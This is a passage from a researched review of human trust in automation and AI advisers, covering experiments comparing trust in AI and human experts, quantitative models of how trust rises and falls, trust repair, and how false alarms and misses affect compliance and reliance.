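Initial preferences also depend on the subject. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), an account of research at the Wharton School, reports that people say they prefer ethical advice from a human, but that their aversion to AI advice shrinks as they see more of it. Trust starts low and rises with experience, which is the opposite of what the schema predicts. This result may differ from those of the forecasting studies because ethical advice is not followed by a correct answer that could show people the AI was wrong.

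### Working with an experienced colleague

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey tried to extend the perfect automation schema to AI and found nearly the opposite. They ran three online experiments, each lasting about ten minutes and with 268 to 281 participants in the final analysis. Participants made ten decisions using recommendations from a source described as an AI based on neural networks, an established decision support system with fixed rules, or a colleague with considerable experience. The researchers told everyone that the source was more than 90% reliable.

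In the first experiment, participants decided on loans for fictional applicants. In the second, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to be possibly malignant. In the third, they estimated the share of reactive particles, shown as orange dots among blue ones, in containers at a chemical plant. Half of the participants received ten correct recommendations, while the other half received an obviously wrong one on the seventh trial, such as a full loan for an applicant with no job and large debts.

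Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the source from 0 to 100. They also rated how willing they would be to have that kind of source judge them, with no one else involved, from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely").

| Task | Rating | AI | Decision support system | Experienced colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Trust (0–100) | 76.35 | 78.31 | 84.73 |
| | Willingness to be judged (1–7) | 3.68 | 3.93 | 2.79 |
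| X-rays | Trust (0–100) | 65.74 | 69.57 | 82.60 |
| | Willingness to be judged (1–7) | 2.35 | 3.10 | 2.19 |
| Chemical plant | Trust (0–100) | 66.75 | 67.13 | 78.75 |
| | Willingness to be judged (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.03 | 2.35 |

Participants trusted the colleague more than either machine in all three tasks. The gap ranged from 6 to 17 points and was smallest for loans, the only task that did not involve measuring an image. This is surprising, since machines are well suited to measuring images. Rieger and colleagues first suspected that the personal details shown with each X-ray had made a human seem more suitable, so they removed all personal details from the chemical plant task. The preference for the colleague remained.

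A single failure had a modest effect on trust. In the loan task, trust averaged 77.71 among people who had seen the failure and 81.48 among those who had not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the other two tasks, the failure clearly lowered trust. But in the loan and X-ray experiments, participants were no more forgiving of the colleague than of the machines.

The result does not seem to depend on measuring trust with a single question. Rieger and colleagues repeated the error-free part of the X-ray experiment with the Checklist for Trust, and people again trusted the colleague more than the machines. The two measures correlated at 0.84.

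The researchers had expected people to see an AI that learns as more expert than a system with fixed rules, but they found almost no difference in trust between the two. This is some evidence against the idea that invariance shapes how people respond to machines, because a system that learns is less invariant. Perhaps participants saw both as black boxes and paid little attention to how either worked. Participants did see the colleague as more responsible than either system. In the loan task, their average agreement that the source took responsibility for its actions was 5.08 out of 7 for the colleague, 3.66 for the AI and 3.40 for the decision support system. People may trust a colleague partly because a colleague has to answer for mistakes.

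The evidence on forgiveness is less conclusive than the evidence on overall trust. With at most 50 people in each combination of source and failure, a small difference in forgiveness could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also excluded people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether those people had been inattentive or too trusting. This removed 19, 32 and 26 people from the three failure groups of 150 each. If some of them were the most trusting participants, the true effect of a failure on trust may be smaller than it appears. Participants also may not have believed that the colleague was real, since they saw only a description on a screen.

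### Being judged by the same source

The preference reversed when participants imagined being assessed themselves. For loans, they preferred to be judged by either machine rather than by the colleague. For X-rays, they preferred the decision support system to the colleague, but did not prefer the AI to the colleague. In the chemical plant experiment, they imagined living near a storage site for the containers. They preferred the AI to the colleague, but had no clear preference between the decision support system and the colleague.

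Rieger and colleagues suggest that people being assessed want consistent treatment without personal bias, and expect it from a machine. People who work with an adviser may care more about broad expertise and intuition. The experiments did not test this explanation.

Even with this reversal, participants on the whole did not want any of the sources to judge them alone. Every average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, and the colleague's was the lowest. Besides point of view, the two questions differed in how much control the source had. As advice-takers, participants made the final decision and could overrule a bad recommendation, but the question about being judged gave the source complete control. People might be happy to take advice from a human whose judgment they can check, but worry about the same human's prejudices when nobody can check that judgment.

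### Comparing AI with an expert and a novice

The older and newer results could both be right if people trust machines more than novices but less than experts. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, 2023) tested this in an online experiment with simulated X-rays. They told participants that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Every participant received perfect support, then support with errors, then perfect support again, so the researchers could see trust rise, fall and recover in the same person.

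People trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and their estimates of reliability followed the same order. This fits both the soldier experiments, where the human was another student, and the 2022 experiments, where the human was an experienced colleague.

Trust fell when the errors came and recovered when they stopped. Forgiveness did not differ between the three sources, even though the AI's errors should have seemed most disappointing when compared with the novice's. People trust AI less than human experts throughout but respond to a failure in the same way, a pattern that Rieger, Manzey and colleagues name in the title of their paper, *Imperfect Automation Schema*.

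Medical professionals may not share this preference for human experts. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, radiologists and other physicians who read chest X-rays rated advice from an AI above advice from a human expert. People who can judge the advice for themselves may care less about whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Attitudes may also have changed since the 2022 experiments, which used data collected between November 2020 and April 2021, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

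### Which people lose the most trust?

Some people might forgive machines less, even if most do not. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire to identify them. Some of its ten items measure high expectations, and the rest measure all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each: "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" and "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

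In two studies, people answered a questionnaire about their expectations of machines and their all-or-none thinking, worked with an imperfect aid and reported their trust. Those who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, but those who scored high on expectations did not. The two scores were only weakly related, and Huber and colleagues concluded that they probably measure separate traits.

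This is a problem for the original explanation of the schema, in which high expectations cause the disappointment. If that were right, the people who expected the most from machines should have lost the most trust in them. But someone can expect machines to do very well and still accept an occasional error, or expect little and treat the first error as proof that the machine is useless.

High expectations help predict how much people trust a machine overall. This was true for F-16 pilots' trust in their aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, and for people's trust in a simulated robot in two studies. In those studies, all-or-none thinking was not related to higher trust. These results conflict less with Huber and colleagues' finding than they seem to, because how much a person trusts a machine is different from how much trust they lose after an error. Someone with high expectations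 may trust a machine more both before and after it fails.

*Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of people's confidence in robots that assess threats, found that all-or-none thinking was associated with lower trust overall. This association was among the most robust of those tested. The paper's explanation is that all-or-none thinking reduces trust when the machine makes errors. Security robots must often decide on incomplete information, so errors are likely, and people who expect perfection may lose trust quickly.

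Gibson and colleagues point out that answers to the items within each part of the original scale were not very consistent with one another. Their revised version was more consistent, but it was about as good as the original at predicting whether people saw a system as trustworthy, planned to depend on it or endorsed its use. A more basic limitation is that both scales cover only machines. Someone who agrees that a machine is broken after one error may be just as quick to dismiss a colleague who makes one. To show that all-or-none thinkers are especially hard on machines, researchers would also need to measure how these thinkers respond to human error.

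### How much of the schema survives?

Whether people expect machines to do better than humans, and trust them more, depends on how expert the humans are. Students expected fewer errors from a contrast detector than from another student, and participants in an X-ray study trusted an AI more than a human novice. But laypeople usually trust a human expert more than a machine.

"Nearly perfect" also overstates what people expect. Students came close to expecting that when they predicted 93% accuracy for the contrast detector, but other participants were less optimistic. In Rieger and colleagues' three experiments, participants estimated their source's reliability at 75% to 85% on average, although it had been right in at least nine of ten trials. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people often underestimate imperfect automation because they expected perfection and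 overreacted to its errors. That cannot be the main reason in the loan experiment, because participants rated the colleague's reliability no higher than the machines', and even those who had seen no errors gave an average estimate of only 86%.

The claim that people forgive machines less has less support. In experiments that compared how failures affected trust in machines and in people, trust in each fell by similar amounts. The best evidence for the claim comes from choices about money, where seeing a model's errors led people to bet on a less accurate human, either themselves or a stranger. But these choices also reflect a wish for control and a tendency to favour the human when people are equally confident in both. The type of error may matter too. Participants in the X-ray and loan experiments saw only a few obvious failures by a source that was otherwise right, while the forecasters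 saw a model miss by some amount almost every time. People may forgive a machine more easily for a clear mistake than for being slightly wrong almost every time.

To settle the question, an experiment would need to have a machine and a human expert make the same errors, over a long enough series, and measure both trust and choice. None of the experiments here does all of this. Until one does, an employer who replaces an experienced recruiter with software can expect managers to trust the software less from the start. If the software replaces a trainee, they may trust it more.

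## How does trust rise and fall as a system succeeds and fails?

People's trust in a monitoring system changes with the record it builds up as they use it. Bonnie Muir published a theory of how this happens in 1994. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir combined two accounts of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described what people mean by trust, such as expecting someone to be competent at their job, and Rempel and colleagues had described how trust develops over a relationship.

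The theory has three parts. Predictability is how well an operator can tell what the machine will do from one moment to the next. Dependability is how far the operator can count on it to do its job. Faith is the belief that it will also cope with new situations. Muir expected trust to develop in that order. A new operator can only watch what an alarm does. After several correct alarms the operator may start to count on it, and may eventually expect it to detect a kind of overheating that nobody at the plant has seen. Lee and See later reworked these ideas into performance, process and purpose, as *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) explains.

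Muir and Moray tested the theory in 1996 with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. They also monitored automation more when they trusted it less. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* reports that their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. But trust developed in the reverse of the order Muir had predicted. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) summarises the result as trust beginning with faith, then moving to dependability and finally to predictability.

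That order makes some sense, because a newcomer has no record to go on. But Jieun Lee did not find it when repeating the experiment with 12 male students, then with engineering students, and applying the same questions to a driving simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust from the start. Samples this small make it hard to be confident about any fixed order of stages. The link between trust and perceived competence seems more secure.

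### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray used a similar plant to track how trust changed from one trial to the next. The operator ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the task, in which operators tried to produce as much orange juice as possible without burning it or having to send it through the plant again.

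In the 1992 experiment, operators completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. One fault lasted a single trial, while the other affected every trial on the day it occurred. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked properly and fell sharply when it failed. The effects of both faults were spread over several trials, as John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), also reports.

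Lee and Moray summarised these changes in an equation. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give it with the fitted coefficients:

trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.740 × 0.400 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.062 × 0.210 × performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 is the one before. Trust is the operator's rating, from 1 to 10. Performance is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. Fault is 0 when the pump works properly, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when it differs from its setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%, respectively. The full equation also has a random error term for changes that the other terms do not explain.

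If the pump has a fault of size 4 for one trial but the operator keeps performance up, trust falls by 0.740 × 4, or 2.96 points. Each rating carries over 57% of the previous one, so 57% of the drop would remain on the next trial, but the fault(t−1) term adds back 40% of the drop. That leaves 17%, or about half a point. If the fault also lowers performance by 20 percentage points, trust falls by another 1.24 points, and 36% of that second drop remains on the next trial.

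A continuous fault of the same size lowers trust more. If performance is unchanged, trust is 2.96 points lower on the first trial and 3.46 points lower on the second, and eventually levels off about 4.1 points lower than it would have been without the fault. Researchers call this gradual response "inertia". Older trials affect trust only through the previous trial's values. According to Raeth and Reising, Lee and Moray tried adding values from two and three trials back, but this did not improve the fit.

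The way Lee and Moray asked for ratings may have strengthened the link between trust and performance. Their instructions described trust as one of four criteria on which operators would assess the plant's performance. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, suggest that this wording could have led operators to base their trust ratings on performance and ignore other things that affected the plant.

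### When do operators take over?

An operator who loses trust in an automatic system may still keep using it, because they may have even less confidence in doing the job by hand. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. An operator who loses self-confidence after a bad spell of manual control may therefore return to automatic control even though it has not improved.

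John Lee found that trust, self-confidence and individual biases together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results. The individual biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. These percentages do not measure how much trust explains by itself, since some operators preferred one kind of control.

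People also seem to need more than a slight difference between their trust in automation and their self-confidence before they switch modes. Gao and Lee subtract self-confidence from trust to get a preference for automatic control, and assume that operators switch only when this preference passes a threshold in either direction. Suppose both attitudes run from 0 to 1, self-confidence stays at 0.6 and the threshold is 0.3. An operator who starts in automatic control will not take over until trust drops below 0.3. Once in manual control, they will not switch back until trust rises above 0.9. Between those levels, two operators with the same trust may behave differently because one of them has recently seen a failure.

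The threshold helps explain why, in an experiment with 24 people, operators usually spent all or none of a four-minute trial in automatic control. Gao and Lee's model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much operators used automatic control. But Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit the same data, so these figures do not measure how well it would predict new operators' behaviour.

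### How much does one success or failure change trust?

Lee and Moray's operators saw very few separate faults. Yang and colleagues studied how more frequent errors affect trust. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each, then had them write about famous people for four minutes to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An "image recognition algorithm" then recommended one of the two, and they could change their answer. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid on a slider scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group.

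| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Participant's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In trials where the participant's own answers were the same, a failure by the aid changed trust about two and a half to three times as much as a success did. If three successes make up for one failure, trust should stay about level in an aid that is right three-quarters of the time and fall in one that is right less often. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 in the group with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. A typical success or failure had about the same effect in all three groups, so people trusted the least reliable aid least because they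 had seen it fail most often.

Participants' trust in the aid also rose more when it was right and they had been wrong. Trust and self-confidence are therefore harder to treat as separate, because the same trial can raise trust and lower self-confidence. People who are good at a task may also come to trust an aid more slowly, since they have fewer chances to see it correct them.

The same mistake by the aid lowered trust by 5.0 points when a participant who had been right ended up with the wrong answer, but by only 3.7 points when the participant kept the right one. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. In their example, a medical system wrongly clears two patients of cancer risk. One insists on an examination anyway, and doctors find and remove the growths in time. The other doesn't have the examination and develops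 cancer. People may lose more trust in the system after the second case, even though it made the same mistake both times.

However, participants in the experiment chose whether to follow the aid, so they differed in more than the outcome. Someone who gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one probably trusted it more at that moment and so had more trust to lose. That person had also been misled, whereas someone who kept the right answer had only disagreed with the aid. To isolate the effect of the outcome, researchers would have to vary it independently of whether people followed the advice.

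Outcome bias is also partly reasonable here. Errors that people can catch do less harm, so of two equally accurate aids, the one whose mistakes are easier to notice is safer to use. But when an error does no damage only because the operator was lucky, the operator should not find that reassuring.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around three patterns from earlier experiments. A person's current trust depends on their previous trust, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles down with experience. Their model has two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones:

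predicted trust = a / (a + b)

Trust is modeled as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 to 1, whose average is a/(a + b). Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to b. These amounts and the starting values of a and b can vary from person to person.

Suppose an operator starts with a = 8 and b = 2. Each success has a weight of 1, and each failure has a weight of 3.

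| Stage | a | b | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After 10 successes | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| After 1 failure | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |
| After 27 more successes | 45 | 5 | 0.90 |

Ten successes raise trust from 0.80 to 0.90. One failure then lowers it to below 0.80, and it takes 27 more successes to return to 0.90. Recovery is slow partly because a failure counts for more than a success, and partly because each new success is a smaller share of what the operator has already seen.

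In this model, a failure does not always change trust more than a success does, even with three times the weight, because someone who already distrusts a machine has little trust left to lose. If a = 2 and b = 8, trust starts at 0.20. A success raises it by 0.07, to 0.27, while a failure lowers it by only 0.05, to 0.15.

Over a very long series, predicted trust settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability and the weights given to its successes and failures. If the machine is right 90% of the time and a failure weighs three times as much as a success, this level is (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3), or 0.75. With equal weights it would be 0.90. The lower level doesn't by itself mean that the person trusts the machine too little, since a trust rating is not a probability.

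To test the model, Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. A threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, the model fitted a higher weight to failures than to successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average prediction error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation that used only the detector's performance.

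The Beta model based these predictions on the detector's record, each person's own ratings from the first ten trials, and one in every ten ratings after that. When Guo and Yang used only one in every 25 later ratings, the average error rose to 0.085. The model requires that every result be a clear success or failure, that the person learn of it immediately, and that the machine never improve. A short list of job applicants does not meet these conditions, though a temperature alarm may come close.

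*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes another way to represent the stronger effect of failures, using a set of linear equations similar in form to Lee and Moray's and a rule for switching between them. Trust can then respond to good and bad performance at different rates, and each equation remains fairly easy to interpret.

### Do early failures matter more?

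In the Beta model, an early failure causes a larger immediate drop in trust than a later one. In the example above, a failure on the first trial would lower trust from 0.80 to 0.62, but after 100 successes it would lower trust only from 0.98 to 0.96. Guo and Yang suggest this is one reason their model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's equation, in which a fault of a given size always has the same immediate effect.

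In the Beta model, an early failure lowers final trust by the same amount as a late one. If the operator sees ten successes and one failure, the totals are a = 18 and b = 5 and trust is 0.78, whether the failure comes first or last. In Lee and Moray's equation, the order matters because recent events count for more. Ten good trials after a fault would remove nearly all of its effect, while a fault on the last trial would leave trust low.

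Some evidence suggests that the order of a system's successes and failures affects trust. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a hidden grid for unusual circles alongside a software searcher that reported 20%, 50% or all of the ones it found. Over 63 trials, models that accounted for the order of events were moderately better at predicting the next trust rating. The researchers suggest that people may give more weight to recent experience. If so, a bad first impression should fade as long as the person keeps using the system.

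That condition may not hold for a controller that operators can switch off. If an early failure pushes trust below the point at which operators take over, they will not see the 27 successes that would have restored it. The failure could then do lasting damage to trust even if people give it no special weight.

### Repairing trust after an error

Trust repair is anything meant to restore trust after a failure, such as an apology, an explanation or better performance. Better performance seems to work. Jieun Lee found that trust recovered after a fault as people saw the machine work without errors, and Rieger, Kugler and colleagues found the same with simulated X-rays. This recovery can be slow, so some researchers have tried to speed it up by having the machine apologise.

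Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested how trust changes when a robot succeeds or fails, using a four-legged robot and 30 students. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the student was building. In the other, it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. After a success, the robot showed a happy face and briefly confirmed that it had finished. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Students rated their trust at each stage, and the researchers report the averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

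| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, trust fell by 19.5 points after the failure and rose by 8.6 points after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust recovered 38% of the loss. The gains barely changed after students paused to reflect, but the experiment did not measure trust over days or weeks.

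Every student received the apology, so the experiment cannot show how much of the recovery the apology caused. Trust might have risen anyway as the students' annoyance faded, or because they guessed that the researchers expected the apology to help. A comparison group whose robot failed and then said nothing would have made this clearer.

The apology also seems to have changed some beliefs about the robot more than others. In the fetching task, ratings of its warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence and consistency rose only to the low 60s. This is sensible, since an apology can show concern but not that the robot will find the right brick next time. If an apology raises overall trust without any change in performance, people may become more willing to depend on a machine that is just as likely to fail again. Whether an apology can restore trust after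 a biased decision is a separate question, because people may then doubt the system's integrity as well as its ability.

### How much do people differ?

Most of these experiments found that trust rises gradually with success, falls faster with failure and at least partly recovers. These patterns are averages, though, and individuals can differ widely. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the average loss of trust after the aid's errors ranged from 3.7 to 5.0 points, with standard deviations between 4.2 and 4.6. Some people barely reacted to an error, while others lost about twice the average. Final trust also varied more for the least reliable aid, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points for the 70% aid and 15.0 for the 90% aid. In Naderi and colleagues' study, students' ratings were also furthest apart around the robot's failures.

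General attitudes towards machines explain some of the variation in trust. In Yang and colleagues' study, among people who used equally reliable aids, those who scored 10 points higher on a questionnaire about willingness to trust machines ended with about 4.5 points more trust in the aid. An aid that was right 10 percentage points more often gained about 13 points more trust. Questionnaire scores did not significantly predict how much trust changed after a particular success or failure. People who are inclined to trust machines may therefore keep a higher level of trust throughout, without being more forgiving of each error.

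People may also differ in how far back they look. When Raeth and Reising adapted Lee and Moray's equation for fighter pilots, they assumed that experienced pilots would consider a longer record. In a simulated mission with seven failures, the model's experienced pilot lost less trust than its inexperienced one but took longer to recover in full. A long memory could plausibly slow recovery, but Raeth and Reising predicted this from their assumption and did not observe it in pilots.

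Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three groups. Among those they called Bayesian decision makers, trust responded to the detector's performance and gradually settled, as in the model. Oscillators' ratings kept swinging up and down, so the model predicted them poorly. Disbelievers reported low trust throughout. Four participants gave ratings close to zero almost every time, despite completing 100 trials with a detector that was right at least 70% of the time.

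## Do missed events and false alarms damage trust in the same way?

Misses and false alarms are different mistakes, and an alarm's designers partly choose which one it makes more often. The models of trust in the previous section mostly treat all failures alike.

Suppose the plant's alarm system combines its sensor readings into a single number, which tends to be higher when the reactor is overheating. Because the readings are noisy, a normal reactor sometimes produces a higher number than an overheating one. The designers set a threshold, and the alarm sounds whenever the number passes it. A lower threshold catches more real events but causes more false alarms.

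Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence, treats the quality of the evidence separately from the threshold. Sensitivity is how well a system can tell events from non-events. The response criterion is the amount of evidence it needs before it reports one. Better sensors improve sensitivity, while moving the threshold changes only the criterion. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the usual measure of sensitivity:

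d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real events that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods that do. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. A monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has a d′ of 1.645 − (−1.645) = 3.29. A monitor with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance, and one with a d′ of 5 is nearly perfect.

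### Why most alarms from a good monitor can be false

Suppose this monitor covers 1,000 periods, of which 10 contain a real event. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 events and sounds a false alarm in 49.5 (5%) of the other 990 periods. The monitor is right in 95% of all periods, but only 9.5 of its 59 alarms, or 16%, are real.

An operator who judges the monitor only by its alarms will see about five false ones for every real one, and may conclude that it hardly works. This overlooks the more than 900 periods when the monitor was correctly silent, which are easy to forget because nothing happened. It also overlooks how much an alarm raises the chance of a real event, from 1% in an average period to 16%. After silence, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,900. An operator who ignores the alarms will miss almost every event unless they find it some other way.

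The designers could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold. The table shows what would happen in the same 1,000 periods if sensitivity stayed at 3.29.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Events missed, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 16.8% | 0.1 | 166 | 6% | 83% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 95% |
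| High | 80% | 0.7% | 2 | 7 | 53% | 99% |

The high threshold gives the best reliability but misses two events in ten. If a missed event could destroy the reactor and a false alarm takes a minute to check, the designers may reasonably prefer one of the less reliable settings.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) notes that real events are usually much rarer at work than in laboratory experiments. If half of the 1,000 periods contained an event, 95% of the middle monitor's alarms would be real. Participants in an experiment may therefore have much better reason to believe an alarm than operators using equally sensitive equipment.

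### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer proposed in the early 2000s that compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (not acting or checking while it is silent) respond to different errors. False alarms should lower compliance, so that operators respond slowly or not at all. Misses should lower reliance, so that operators keep watching the gauges and have less attention for other work. This makes sense because if an alarm never misses an event, its false alarms are no reason to check the gauges while it is silent.

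Some early experiments with simulated drones supported this theory, but others hinted that false alarms also lower reliance. One of the latter, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tracked where pilots looked. When false alarms were frequent, pilots looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks. According to the theory, only misses should have this effect. But these studies were too small to settle the matter.

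*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal publication 2007) describes a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and students had to press a key. One group had no aid, and the others heard a spoken alarm. The researchers told students in advance whether the alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it tended to make. Each of the two imperfect alarms was right in 60% of trials.

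| | No aid | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm's hits, out of 40 failures | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Alarm's false alarms, out of 40 other trials | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' own sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

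Misses affected behaviour as the theory predicts. Students whose alarm missed failures tracked the target less well than those with a perfect alarm, presumably because they were watching the gauge. When the alarm sounded, they responded as quickly as the group with the perfect alarm.

False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance. Students who got false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group in the seconds before any alarm or failure, even though their alarm never missed a failure. Overall, they were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

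Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may simply distract people, or may lower trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses. Alternatively, students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. This seems plausible because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Students who knew that an alarm was almost certain had a reason to look early, even if they fully trusted the silence. The experiment also measured behaviour, not trust, and each group had only seven or eight people. It is good evidence that false alarms can disrupt work even while the alarm is silent, but weaker evidence that they do so by lowering trust.

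Other experiments have mixed results on which error is worse. Schuler describes one by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts. They did better with an alarm system that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. In another, by Gérard and Manzey, people's behaviour changed strongly with small changes in how often silence was correct, but not with similar changes in how often alarms were correct.

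In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that the mix of errors made almost no difference to how often people checked the system. Sixty students operated a simulated drill while an alarm told them when a cart on a hidden screen was ready. The four versions of the alarm were equally good at telling ready carts from unready ones, but their thresholds differed, so hit rates ranged from 67% to 91% and false-alarm rates from 3% to 15%. With every version, students checked the cart after about 97% of alarms. How often they checked without an alarm was also about the same across versions. Checking took a click and a moment away from the drill, which earned 3 points a second, while a ready cart was worth 100 points. False alarms may do little to discourage people from responding to alarms when checking is this quick and loses so few points.

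### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Schuler summarises four experiments on this effect by Manzey and colleagues, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant while doing another task. The researchers varied how often real events occurred, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were real, without changing the alarm's sensitivity or threshold.

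When few alarms were real and people could not check them, they ignored many. When they could look up the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding. The cry-wolf effect therefore seems to depend on whether people have the time and information to check alarms, as well as on how much they trust them.

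People who cannot check whether an alarm is real sometimes respond to about the same share of alarms as are correct, which is called probability matching. This works badly when events are rare. An operator who responded to a random 16% of the middle monitor's alarms would act on only about 1.5 of the 10 real events. It would be better to respond to every alarm if missed events do great harm, or to none if a false response does as much harm as a miss.

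### Telling people how reliable an alarm is

Operators could avoid some of these mistakes if they knew how often alarms and silences were correct. Schuler found that people who received this information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who learned it from experience.

People may also discount the figure they receive. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes an experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid in a simulated warehouse was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was always 75% reliable. People who heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who heard 90% were more accurate. But exaggerating an aid's reliability is a poor solution, because people may trust the aid even less once they find out.

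Information about each case can have a larger effect. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss asked 41 students to find targets in simulated radar images. An aid displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, and targets appeared at those rates. With clear images, students reported a target in 18.4, 12.5 and 8.2 of the 24 trials at each confidence level, close to the true numbers of 18, 12 and 6.

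But when the aid displayed 75% confidence that a target was present, students reported one in 63% of the images that had none, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Some increase is sensible, because a target is more likely to be present when the aid displays high confidence. Still, these figures imply that students gave about 17 correct answers in 24, when they would have got 18 by reporting a target every time. When the images were poor, students also followed a confident aid more often if the researchers had described it as an expert system, even though it displayed the same confidence.

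### Is an alarm below 70% reliability worse than none?

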